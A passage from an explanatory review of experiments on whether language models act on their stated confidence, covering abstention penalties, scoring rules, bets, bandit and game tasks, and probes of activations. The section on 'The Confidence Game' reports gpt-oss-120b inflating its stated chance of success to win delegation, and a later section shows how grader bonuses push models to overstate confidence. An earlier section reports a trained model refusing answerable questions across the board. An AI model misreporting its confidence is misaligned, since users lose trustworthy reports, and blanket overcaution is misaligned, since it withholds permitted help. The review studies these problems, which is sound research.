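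Zong and colleagues compared each model's own decisions with a program that ranked its answers by stated confidence and released the same number. The program targeted errors better for GPT-5 mini (0.48 against 0.44), but the model's own decisions were better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama (0.49 against 0.28). The average improvement of 28.7% that they report comes largely from Llama, the weakest of the three. However, the full prompt had the best targeting score of the three payoff prompts in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three question sets, so the benefit of adding the principles looks fairly general.

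Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google documented in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these experiments. Frontier models released since then may handle penalties better, and how the larger models in the *Nature* study responded gives some reason to expect this.

### Rewarding a model for meeting the threshold

A more direct remedy is to train the model with the stated payoffs as its rewards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each of the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt, using the wording from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.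 A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t).

This training failed to teach the model to follow the stated threshold, even though the best policy under the reward is to answer exactly when the probability of being correct exceeds t. As training went on, the model gave fewer wrong answers, but it refused about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated. At a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered, it refused so much that its accuracy often fell below that of a normally trained model. At a threshold of 1, it still gave some wrong answers. It had apparently become more cautious in general without learning to adjust its caution to the prompt. Moon's attempt to teach thresholds with worked examples did somewhat better, but the model still generalised poorly to thresholds it hadn't seen.

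Wu and colleagues blame the noise that randomly drawn thresholds add to training, but the size of the penalties may also have contributed. The deduction for an error reaches 99 points at a threshold of 0.99 and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. About one training problem in a hundred therefore carried a deduction of at least 99 points, against a gain of 1 for a correct answer. A few such cases could teach a model to refuse regardless of the prompt, although training methods that rescale rewards would weaken the effect.

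An equivalent reward avoids these extremes by giving 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering still has the higher expected reward exactly when the probability of being correct exceeds t. Wu and colleagues used this reward in their next method, but they also changed the task. Instead of seeing a threshold, the model stated a confidence with each answer, and the training program averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, which yields a form of the quadratic rule. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show whether the bounded reward alone would have taught the model to follow a stated threshold.

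The second method worked much better, and the model's stated confidence became far more informative. But a program, rather than the model, now decides whether to give the answer. It compares the stated confidence with the user's threshold and withholds the answer if the confidence is too low, so the model can do well without ever weighing a penalty.

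## Numerical reports, bets and decisions compared

An experiment with a full scoring rule can show whether a model changes the probability it states when the payoffs favour stating a different one, which abstention experiments can't. But researchers more often compare the probability a model states in one conversation with the bets or decisions it makes in another.

### Reports under a stated rule

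The closest thing to a direct test is a side experiment in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Models read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of a condition such as structural heart disease. One prompt simply asked for the probability. Another added that the estimate would receive a squared-error score (the quadratic rule), and a third named absolute loss (the linear rule). A fourth told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is.

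Only absolute loss gives a score-maximizing model a reason to move its report, and that move is to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each model's reports moved from those it gave under the plain prompt, averaged over four sets of patients.

| Model | Spread between repeated reports, plain prompt | Change under squared error | Change under absolute loss | Change under Bayesian prompt |
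|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 | 22 | 27 |

Every model's reports shifted about as far under the proper rule as under the improper one. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the shift is hardly more than noise, since two averages of five reports would differ by about 6 points by chance when individual reports have a spread of 9 points. Llama's reports shifted a lot, but equally under both rules, which suggests the model was reacting to the extra text rather than to the formula.

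A model following the absolute-loss rule would have changed its reports much more. It would raise a report of 0.7 to 1, a change of 30 points. If its reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each to the nearer end would produce a typical change of 29 points. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by about 4 points on the heart-disease cases, which Yamin and colleagues chose so that the true probabilities would be spread evenly.

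GPT-5 may still have understood the rule. Both prompts asked for the model's "best probability estimate", and neither told it to minimize the loss, so a model that kept reporting 0.7 may have been doing what the prompt asked. Yamin and colleagues report only the size of the changes, not their direction. They wanted to know whether the stated beliefs were stable, and a model that ignores the scoring rule does well by that standard.

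A sharper experiment would tell the model to maximize its expected score and use several penalties with different best reports. Suppose the model's credence, measured in separate conversations, is 0.7, and the rule deducts the distance between report and outcome raised to some power k. For k greater than 1, the best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(k − 1)).

| Penalty | Best report at a credence of 0.7 | Expected points lost by reporting 0.7 |
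|---|---|---|
| Distance (linear rule) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Distance squared (quadratic rule) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Distance cubed | 0.60 | 0.012 |

A model that uses the formula should raise its report under the linear rule and lower it under the cubic one. A model that gives bolder reports whenever a prompt mentions points would raise its report under both, and a model that reports honestly under any rule would keep reporting 0.7. The experimenter would also give the model the same three problems as exercises, with the credence supplied, to check that it can find the best report.

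### Decisions that any preferences would allow

In their main experiment, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states. Economists who run such tests on people can assume that the subjects want more money. But nobody knows what preferences a language model has, if any, and a prompt can't credibly offer it payment. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that should hold whatever the model's preferences are.

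Suppose a model states a probability of 0.7 for two patients, one ill and one healthy. If 0.7 is its actual belief about both, it can't tell which one is ill and should be equally likely to diagnose either. If it diagnoses the ill patient more often, its decisions use information that the stated probability leaves out. No utility function can explain the difference, because utilities depend on outcomes, and the stated probability is supposed to include the model's information about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues prove that the argument also covers an agent that dislikes risk or systematically overweights small probabilities, as long as any randomness in its choices is unrelated to the patient.

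Their other main test is simpler. As the stated probability of illness rises, a model should never become less likely to choose "yes" over "no". The probability at which it switches depends on its preferences, but it should not switch back.

The probability and the decision came from separate conversations. In experiments on people, stating a belief can change what the person does next. If a model wrote 0.7 and then made the decision in the same conversation, the number would be in its context, and a matching decision might only show that the model can agree with its own text.

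The decision prompt gave no payoffs. It asked whether the model could decide, and then what it would decide if it had to. The table shows how much adding the true diagnosis to the stated probability improved a statistical program's predictions of the model's decisions. If the stated probability were the model's belief, adding the diagnosis should not improve the predictions.

| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
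|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the improvement was below 5% on three of the four sets of patients, and its decisions never significantly reversed as its stated probability rose. Llama was the only model whose choices between "yes" and "no" significantly reversed in this way, and only on the diabetes cases. Choices that involved declining to decide were less orderly.

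The size of these discrepancies is uncertain, though. A second measure estimates how much information the decision and the diagnosis share once the stated probability is known. It was above zero for all 16 combinations of model and patients, and highest for Llama on infant crying, where the table shows almost no discrepancy. The tests can also reveal a problem but not rule one out. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the test for hidden information.

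Noise in the reports could also make a model fail the test even if its decisions fit its credences perfectly. Suppose a model always acts on its credence, but the number it states is that credence plus a random error. Among patients with the same stated number, the model will then tend to have higher credences for those who are ill, so it will diagnose them more often and fail the test. The models' repeated reports on the same patient differed by about 10 points, so noise probably accounts for some of the measured discrepancy.

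### One hidden number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assume that a model has one hidden number for each case, which they interpret as its degree of belief, and that each of its responses reflects that number with some noise. If this is right, an observer who infers the number from some of the responses should be able to predict the rest.

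The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three about probability and 13 asking for a decision.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model might get an instruction to recommend a kidney test if the probability of disease exceeds one third, a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, and a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. If p is the probability of disease, 2p − (1 − p) is positive exactly when p exceeds one third, so all three call for the same choice. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

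For the strongest models, the inferred number predicted unseen responses well. It ranked the model's responses to two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, asking once for a numerical probability gave over 90% of this predictive power, so their stated numbers were good measures of whatever drove their decisions. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer measures.

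A model could rank cases correctly, acting on the likeliest first, and still act far too rarely because its threshold is wrong. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the hidden number at which each model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the instructed threshold. Of their three example models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also treated equivalent prompts differently, often requiring a higher probability to place a bet than to make the same choice in another wording. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this reluctance, but it was largely absent in the strongest models.

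This is the best evidence so far that a recent model can apply stated payoffs to its own uncertainty, but it is in tension with RiskEval, in which GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini kept answering despite huge penalties. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Smolin and Wilder's models judged facts about a patient, a player or an experiment, while RiskEval's had to judge their own answers to exam questions. Smolin and Wilder's instructed thresholds never exceeded one third, so the payoffs always favoured acting on weak suspicion and never required a model to hold back until it was, say, 90% sure.

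Their results also make it harder to compare answers from separate conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. The choice of passage accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. If a model reasons its way to 0.6 in one conversation and 0.8 in another, its stated probability from the first will look inconsistent with its bet from the second, even if each fits the reasoning before it.

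### Bets against a market price

A bet at a known price is a stricter test of a stated number, because the right side to take depends on whether the number is above or below the price. Suppose the rain forecaster has a credence of 0.7 and a market sells a contract that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.6 she should bet on rain, and at 0.8 she should bet against it, even though she still thinks rain is likely. How much she should stake depends on her preferences. If she cares only about her average winnings, she should stake everything she is allowed to. If her utility is the logarithm of her capital, she should stake (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 1/4 of her capital when the price is 0.6.

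Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, ran this test with open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence, and also measured it from the probabilities the models gave to a one-letter answer. They then showed each model the market's probability, told it to maximize either average winnings or their logarithm, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

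With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the optimum implied by their stated confidence than a bet of zero would have been. Poor arithmetic about stakes could explain this, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models chose the right side. No model did so more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the wrong side more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so this looks like a gap between comprehension and behaviour.

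The sides the models took under the two goals had a correlation of roughly 85% to 90%, so the models were not betting at random. They may have bet on the outcome they rated as likely without comparing their credence with the price. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who did this would take the wrong side at a price of 0.8.

The design partly excuses the models' bets. They stated their confidence before seeing the market price, which a sensible forecaster would take into account. The prompt also stressed that the market was fair, which could suggest that no bet was worth making. A model that moved its credence part of the way towards the price would have reason to bet less, but not to switch sides. If it adopted the price completely, neither side would have an advantage, and its choice would not be evidence of its earlier belief.

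Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should be more likely to keep the answers it is more confident in. On a scale from −1 (the reverse) to 1 (perfect consistency), GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The result can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when confidence was measured by the probabilities behind its answer and 0.64 when measured by the share of repeated attempts that agreed.

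*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In one of its experiments, models chose which contracts to accept and gained or lost money depending on whether they succeeded. Their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. However, this test of rationality is lenient, because it assumes only that a rational agent prefers more profit to less and infers each model's utility curve from its choices. A model that is far too risk-averse or risk-seeking for the stated payoffs could pass if its choices fit some utility curve that rises with profit.

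### When a higher number earns more

So far the model has had no stake in the number it states. In practice, a confident report may bring its own reward, for instance because a user is more likely to rely on it. Add to the quadratic rule a bonus of b points for each unit of reported probability. The expected score becomes

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + br.

The expected score has slope −2(r − p) + b in the report r, so it is highest at r = p + b/2. With a credence p of 0.7 and a bonus b of 0.2, the best report is 0.8. Compared with reporting 0.7, it loses 0.01 points in accuracy and gains 0.02 from the bonus.

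The same thing happens with any smooth proper rule and any bonus that rises steadily with the report. The expected score peaks at the honest report, so its slope there is zero, while the bonus has a positive slope. A slightly higher report therefore always increases the expected total, however small the bonus, unless the credence is already 1.

A user who relies on the forecaster only above some level of confidence creates a fixed bonus for reaching that level. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 for any report of at least 0.6. A forecaster with a credence of p below 0.6 loses (0.6 − p)² in expected score by reporting 0.6, so it gains by exaggerating when p is between about 0.28 and 0.6.

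*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a harder case, in which no scoring rule punishes errors. A user can do a task herself for a net gain of 0.5, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to attempt it and receive 1 if the agent succeeds. Delegating is worth it when the agent's chance of success exceeds 0.6. The agent knows its chance, which is either 0.85 or 0.15, and reports one of these two numbers. It keeps the fee even if it fails.

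Only reputation restrains the agent, since there is a second round and the user sees whether a delegated task succeeded. But the user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a confident report. A false report would then not hurt the agent's reputation, so strategic agents would start making them.

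In one experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b played the agent and was told its chance of success, so that any distortion could not come from misjudging it. Across 100 combinations of the user's initial trust and the weight on the current round, the model reported 0.85 for 56% of the tasks on which its chance was 0.15, and for 98% of the tasks on which its chance was 0.85.

This shows that the model can change its reported number when another would earn a higher payoff, but not that it would do so without being told to. The prompt described the model as "STRATEGIC", stated that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximize its payoff. A model that follows these instructions behaves like a score-maximizing reporter under the linear rule.

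When the current round counted most, theory predicts that a strategic agent should always claim 0.85 on the hard tasks, but the model did so on only 72% of them. Arghal and colleagues had asked it to state, before choosing, the payoff it expected from each report in this round and the next. In about two thirds of responses, those figures favoured one report, and the model chose that report 95% of the time. In the rest, the figures were tied. The model's mistake was to underestimate how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report. It put the chance at 68% on average in situations where she was certain to delegate.

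The rate of false reports was also lower when the model had to list its expected payoffs (56%) than when the prompt asked only for the report and said less about the user (86%). The prompts differed in other ways too, so explicit calculation may not explain the whole difference.

In a second experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered them once plainly and once as the agent in the game.

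| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 0.9 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

In the game, overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones half as well, and 56% of reports were exactly 1. This loss of information is clearer evidence of distortion than the rise in overconfidence.

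On questions where the model had reported a confidence below 0.6 when asked plainly, it claimed at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Some of those reports would probably have been higher if the model had been asked plainly a second time, because selecting low reports also selects reports that were low by chance. Both experiments involve a single model.

### Rules used in training

A scoring rule in a prompt can only influence a model that reads it, works out which report scores best and acts on the result. A rule used in training can shape the model's reports without any of these steps. Suppose a model answers 70% of a group of questions correctly and can't tell the questions apart. If a program scores its stated confidence with the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 has the highest average score, so training moves the model's reports on these questions towards 0.7. Afterwards it can report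 0.7 even when the prompt mentions no rule. Training with the linear rule would instead push the reports to 1.

Wu, Liu and colleagues had more success training a model to state its confidence than training it to obey a threshold in the prompt. This may be because stating confidence is a single habit, while obeying a threshold requires the model to adjust its behaviour to each new number.

A proper scoring rule can reward wrong answers when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the quadratic rule, an honest reporter with probability p of being right has an expected score of 1 − p + p². That is 0.79 at p = 0.7 but 1 at p = 0, so a model could get the maximum score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this. The expected total becomes 1 + p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, and the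 best confidence report is still p.

The derivation about bonuses also applies to training. If the people or programs that grade a model's responses give confident ones higher scores, the extra score acts like the term br, and training will push a model with a credence of 0.7 towards reporting 0.8. The model need not have a strategy, a view of the user or any information that confidence is rewarded. Its prompt may contain no incentive, in which case telling it to ignore the payoffs would change nothing.

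## Evidence from other decision tasks and from models' internal states

Abstaining, betting and stating a confidence all require a model to judge what it knows, and it may judge badly. In some other tasks, the prompt contains everything needed to find the best choice. If models still choose badly there, poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason they make bad decisions.

### Finding the best option and choosing another

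One such task is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the prompt describes a room with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average that the player doesn't know. The player presses a button 50 times in all, seeing the reward after each press. A player who always presses the button that has given the best rewards so far may never find a better one, but continuing to experiment wastes presses on bad buttons.

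A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, values each button at its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more often. The player then presses the button with the highest value. An untried button gets the largest bonus, so the player tries every button before favouring any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model played 64 versions of the game. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it identified the button that actually had the highest value. A choice was optimal if the model pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The table shows the share of all decisions in each group, as reported in the 2026 conference version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents*.

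| Calculation | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Schmied and colleagues report that 87% of the calculations were correct, although the top row of their table adds up to 90%. After a correct calculation, the model chose greedily 64% of the time and optimally only 24%. After a wrong one, it chose optimally 6% of the time, so the calculation did have some influence.

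By these definitions, a choice can be greedy without being optimal only while some button remains untried. The model therefore failed by calculating that an untried button was best and then pressing one it had already tried. When Schmied and colleagues had the players try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B performed nearly as well as the rule.

It is less clear whether the familiar button was a bad choice. In ordinary play with 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models had lost less reward than the rule after 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short. A player with so few presses may do well to explore less than the rule recommends. But the model was instructed to act on the calculated values and usually didn't.

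A model trained on examples of the rule's choices did about as well as the rule, whether or not the examples included written reasoning. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between what a model calculates and what it chooses only in Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, though they also found greedy play in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Rock-paper-scissors requires almost no calculation, since the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, tested 20 models and found that they state this strategy correctly but favour some moves when they play. An opponent who notices can exploit this. If a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, someone who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a fifth.

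Guo and colleagues suspected that the models had picked up a preference for certain words from their training text, so they removed the meaning from the options. The models still favoured certain positions in the list. OpenAI's o1 preferred the first option, DeepSeek-V3 the middle one, and DeepSeek-R1 the first and last.

This gap is weaker than the one in the bandit problem. Against an opponent who plays at random, every move is equally good, so no single move contradicts the strategy the model stated. Only the frequencies of its moves can, and a model that plays each round in a separate conversation has no access to them. The result shows that models are poor at randomizing, which is different from failing to act on a belief.

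### When the wording of the options decides

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model has one best move and no need to randomize. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play this game for 50 rounds against copies of themselves. The prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When asked only for a move, the three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected. When the larger models reasoned step by step first, their distance from equilibrium fell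 from 2.00 to between 0.00 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means equilibrium play and 2 means constant cooperation.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the larger models can play the equilibrium, but that something inside them overrides this ability. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to a running set of numbers called activations. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations after any layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. In Llama 3 8B, "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate" through the first 24 of the 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then climbed to 95% near the end, before the final layer lowered it to 39%. It also rose sharply in the late layers of the two larger models they examined, but ended higher, at 82% in Llama 3 70B and 59% in Qwen2.5 72B.

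They then tested whether they could control the choice. They used the subtraction method that Kumaran and colleagues had used on Gemma to find a direction at layer 22 of Llama 3 8B that seemed to correspond to cooperation. At the last position of the prompt only, they set the component of the activations along this direction to a series of values. As the value rose from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 92.5%, and the model's text stayed fluent.

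This is good causal evidence that the direction affects the choice in one small model. But Llama 3 8B is the model that already defects, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't intervene in the larger ones, whose cooperation they want to explain. When they repeated the extraction on fresh prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction, and fixing its value never raised the probability of cooperating above 51%.

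Their own numbers also contradict the main link they draw between the internal readings and behaviour. They claim that the final probabilities of cooperating match how the models play after step-by-step reasoning, and they describe Llama 3 70B as fully cooperative in that setting. But Llama 3 70B, which had the highest final probability of cooperating, had a distance from equilibrium of 0.00 in that setting, which by their definition means mutual defection.

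Their experiments with wording, which changed the game's presentation but kept its structure, are more informative. The table shows how often the first player cooperated in these experiments.

| Presentation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, moves still called Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
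| Moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' constant cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Without these words, the models played a noisy mixture, which suggests that the words had not merely been suppressing an equilibrium strategy the models already had. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5 72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of games, Qwen2.5 32B in 17%, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none.

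The early layers' preference for "Defect" is weak evidence of hidden knowledge too. In the neutral games, the shape of the logit-lens curve depended on which label the prompt listed first, not on the payoffs. An earlier version of the paper reported that the equilibrium move could be decoded from the activations, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos withdrew the result after finding that it came from mixing data from two versions of their code. The evidence best supports the conclusion that particular words can outweigh the payoffs, much as the "I abstain" line did in Moon's experiments.

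### Beliefs decoded from activations

A more direct way to look for unused knowledge is to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts a fact from a language model's activations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes to distinguish two possible failures. A model may form a poor estimate from what it has seen, which they call an observation–belief gap, or act badly on its estimate, a belief–action gap.

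They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, mostly in repeated games with two moves, A and B, against an opponent who played each with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history but not the probabilities. Suppose A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B always earns 5. If q is the probability that the opponent plays A, then A earns 2 + 6q on average, so it is the better move when q exceeds one half. Choosing between A and B is equivalent to choosing between answering and abstaining.

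In four of five comparisons testing the observation–belief gap, probes of the models' activations estimated the hidden facts more accurately than the models did in words. The exception was a word-guessing game, for which Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

One measure of the belief–action gap compares each model's earnings with what it would have earned by making the best move given the probe's estimate. The best move would have increased earnings in about 95% of 1,000 games. That percentage counts any improvement, however small, so it includes games where a model gave only a little probability to the worse move. Llama's results better indicate the size of the gap. Its own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the probe's estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the rest.

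Even so, this doesn't show that the models had an accurate belief and ignored it. Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar statistical model directly on the game history, and it estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. That estimate is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A, and the prompt already contains those rounds. The probe may therefore have recovered the evidence in the prompt rather than a conclusion the model had drawn from it. The models would also have earned more by acting on the estimates they gave in words, and this comparison, which doesn't depend on the probe, matters more for credences.

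Part of the shortfall came from a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best move given the decoded estimate, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability that varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter and not whichever option came first, unlike the position preferences that Guo and colleagues found. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt partly corrected the imbalance but didn't consistently raise earnings.

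Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the activations along the probe's direction to imitate a change in the model's belief about its opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards the ones they made against an opponent matching that belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a simplified form of poker, shifting gpt-oss 20B's activations worked no better than chance. The direction has some influence on the choice but clearly doesn't determine it.

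The gap is smaller in newer models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations aren't public, it largely disappeared in games with two moves but reappeared in games with three.

### Reporting a wall and walking into it

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole map at every step, so bad moves were easy to recognise. For each of the model's 3,194 decisions over 200 runs, the researchers recorded the move it made after reasoning and the move it made when forced to choose immediately.

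They trained probes to read the model's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it chose. Their belief–action gap is how much expected value a move loses compared with the best move, given the decoded beliefs and estimated values. A gap of zero would mean the model always makes the move its decoded beliefs favour.

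| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies whether the model has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe identifies whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe identifies the exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one step out | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Estimated values predict the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Belief–action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by more than 40%, even though the probes became less accurate. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't help by giving the model a more accurate picture of its surroundings. However, the evidence behind the gap measure is weak. With four possible moves, guessing would predict the model's choice 25% of the time, and the values estimated before reasoning predicted it only slightly more often. The gaps before and after reasoning also come from separately estimated values,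 so part of the drop may reflect a change in the measure.

The clearest cases, which don't depend on these estimates, are three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe. In each, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved in that direction anyway. The researchers asked for the report in a separate query. They chose the three failures as illustrations, so they show that this mismatch can happen but not how often.

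In a larger analysis, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points, made the model choose a move and asked it six questions about the current state of the grid. Across 682 changes in the preferred move, the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 14 times. Of 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers remained correct. The model often abandoned a good move without first misreading the grid, at least in the six respects they checked.

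They also tested what controls the move. They told the model, in a sentence added to its unfinished reasoning, that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Pushing the activations towards a particular move succeeded 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning with those from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases.

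Written reasoning can therefore change what the model does, which may help explain why Wu, Tam and colleagues got better decisions by passing an explicit confidence to a separate prompt. But the text doesn't necessarily record how the model decides. The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

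### Models trained to reason

Asking a model to explain itself and training it to reason have different effects. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared them by offering 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They varied the order of the options, whether the prompt described gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They then measured how closely the choices matched those of an agent that always maximizes its average payoff.

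The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models from leading developers, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had choices that correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. The conversational models' choices also shifted with the order of the options and the wording of gains and losses, which hardly affected the reasoning models. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend to depart from the ideal.

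Ge and colleagues compared versions of the open models Qwen and Olmo, and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning came closer to the ideal agent than the conversational ones. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation was much less effective than this training. Most of them made better choices when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a longer mathematical one often undid some of the improvement. Ge and colleagues suggest that these models write more without reasoning better. This could also explain why stepwise prompts barely helped in the exam experiments.

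The advantage shrank when prompts listed 20 or 100 past outcomes instead of stating the probabilities, so that the models had to infer the chances themselves. The leading reasoning models moved moderately away from the ideal agent, but the conversational models and most of the open ones, including reasoning versions, moved much further.

Sampling error may account for part of this. Ge and colleagues illustrate a 70% chance of $100 with a history of 15 wins in 20 attempts, which suggests 75%. If the alternative were a certain $72, the certain payment would be the better choice under the stated probability (the gamble is worth $70 on average), but the gamble would be better under the history ($75). A model that reasons correctly from the history could then choose differently from one given the true probability. Consistent with this, many models chose better with 100 outcomes than with 20.

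The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the correlations are weak evidence about risky choices in general. It also never asked models how likely they were to be right. RiskEval did, and the two reasoning models it tested still almost never abstained. Training for reasoning seems to help models use stated probabilities more than it helps them act on doubts about their own answers, though no experiment has compared the two on the same models.

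### What a probe can show about a credence

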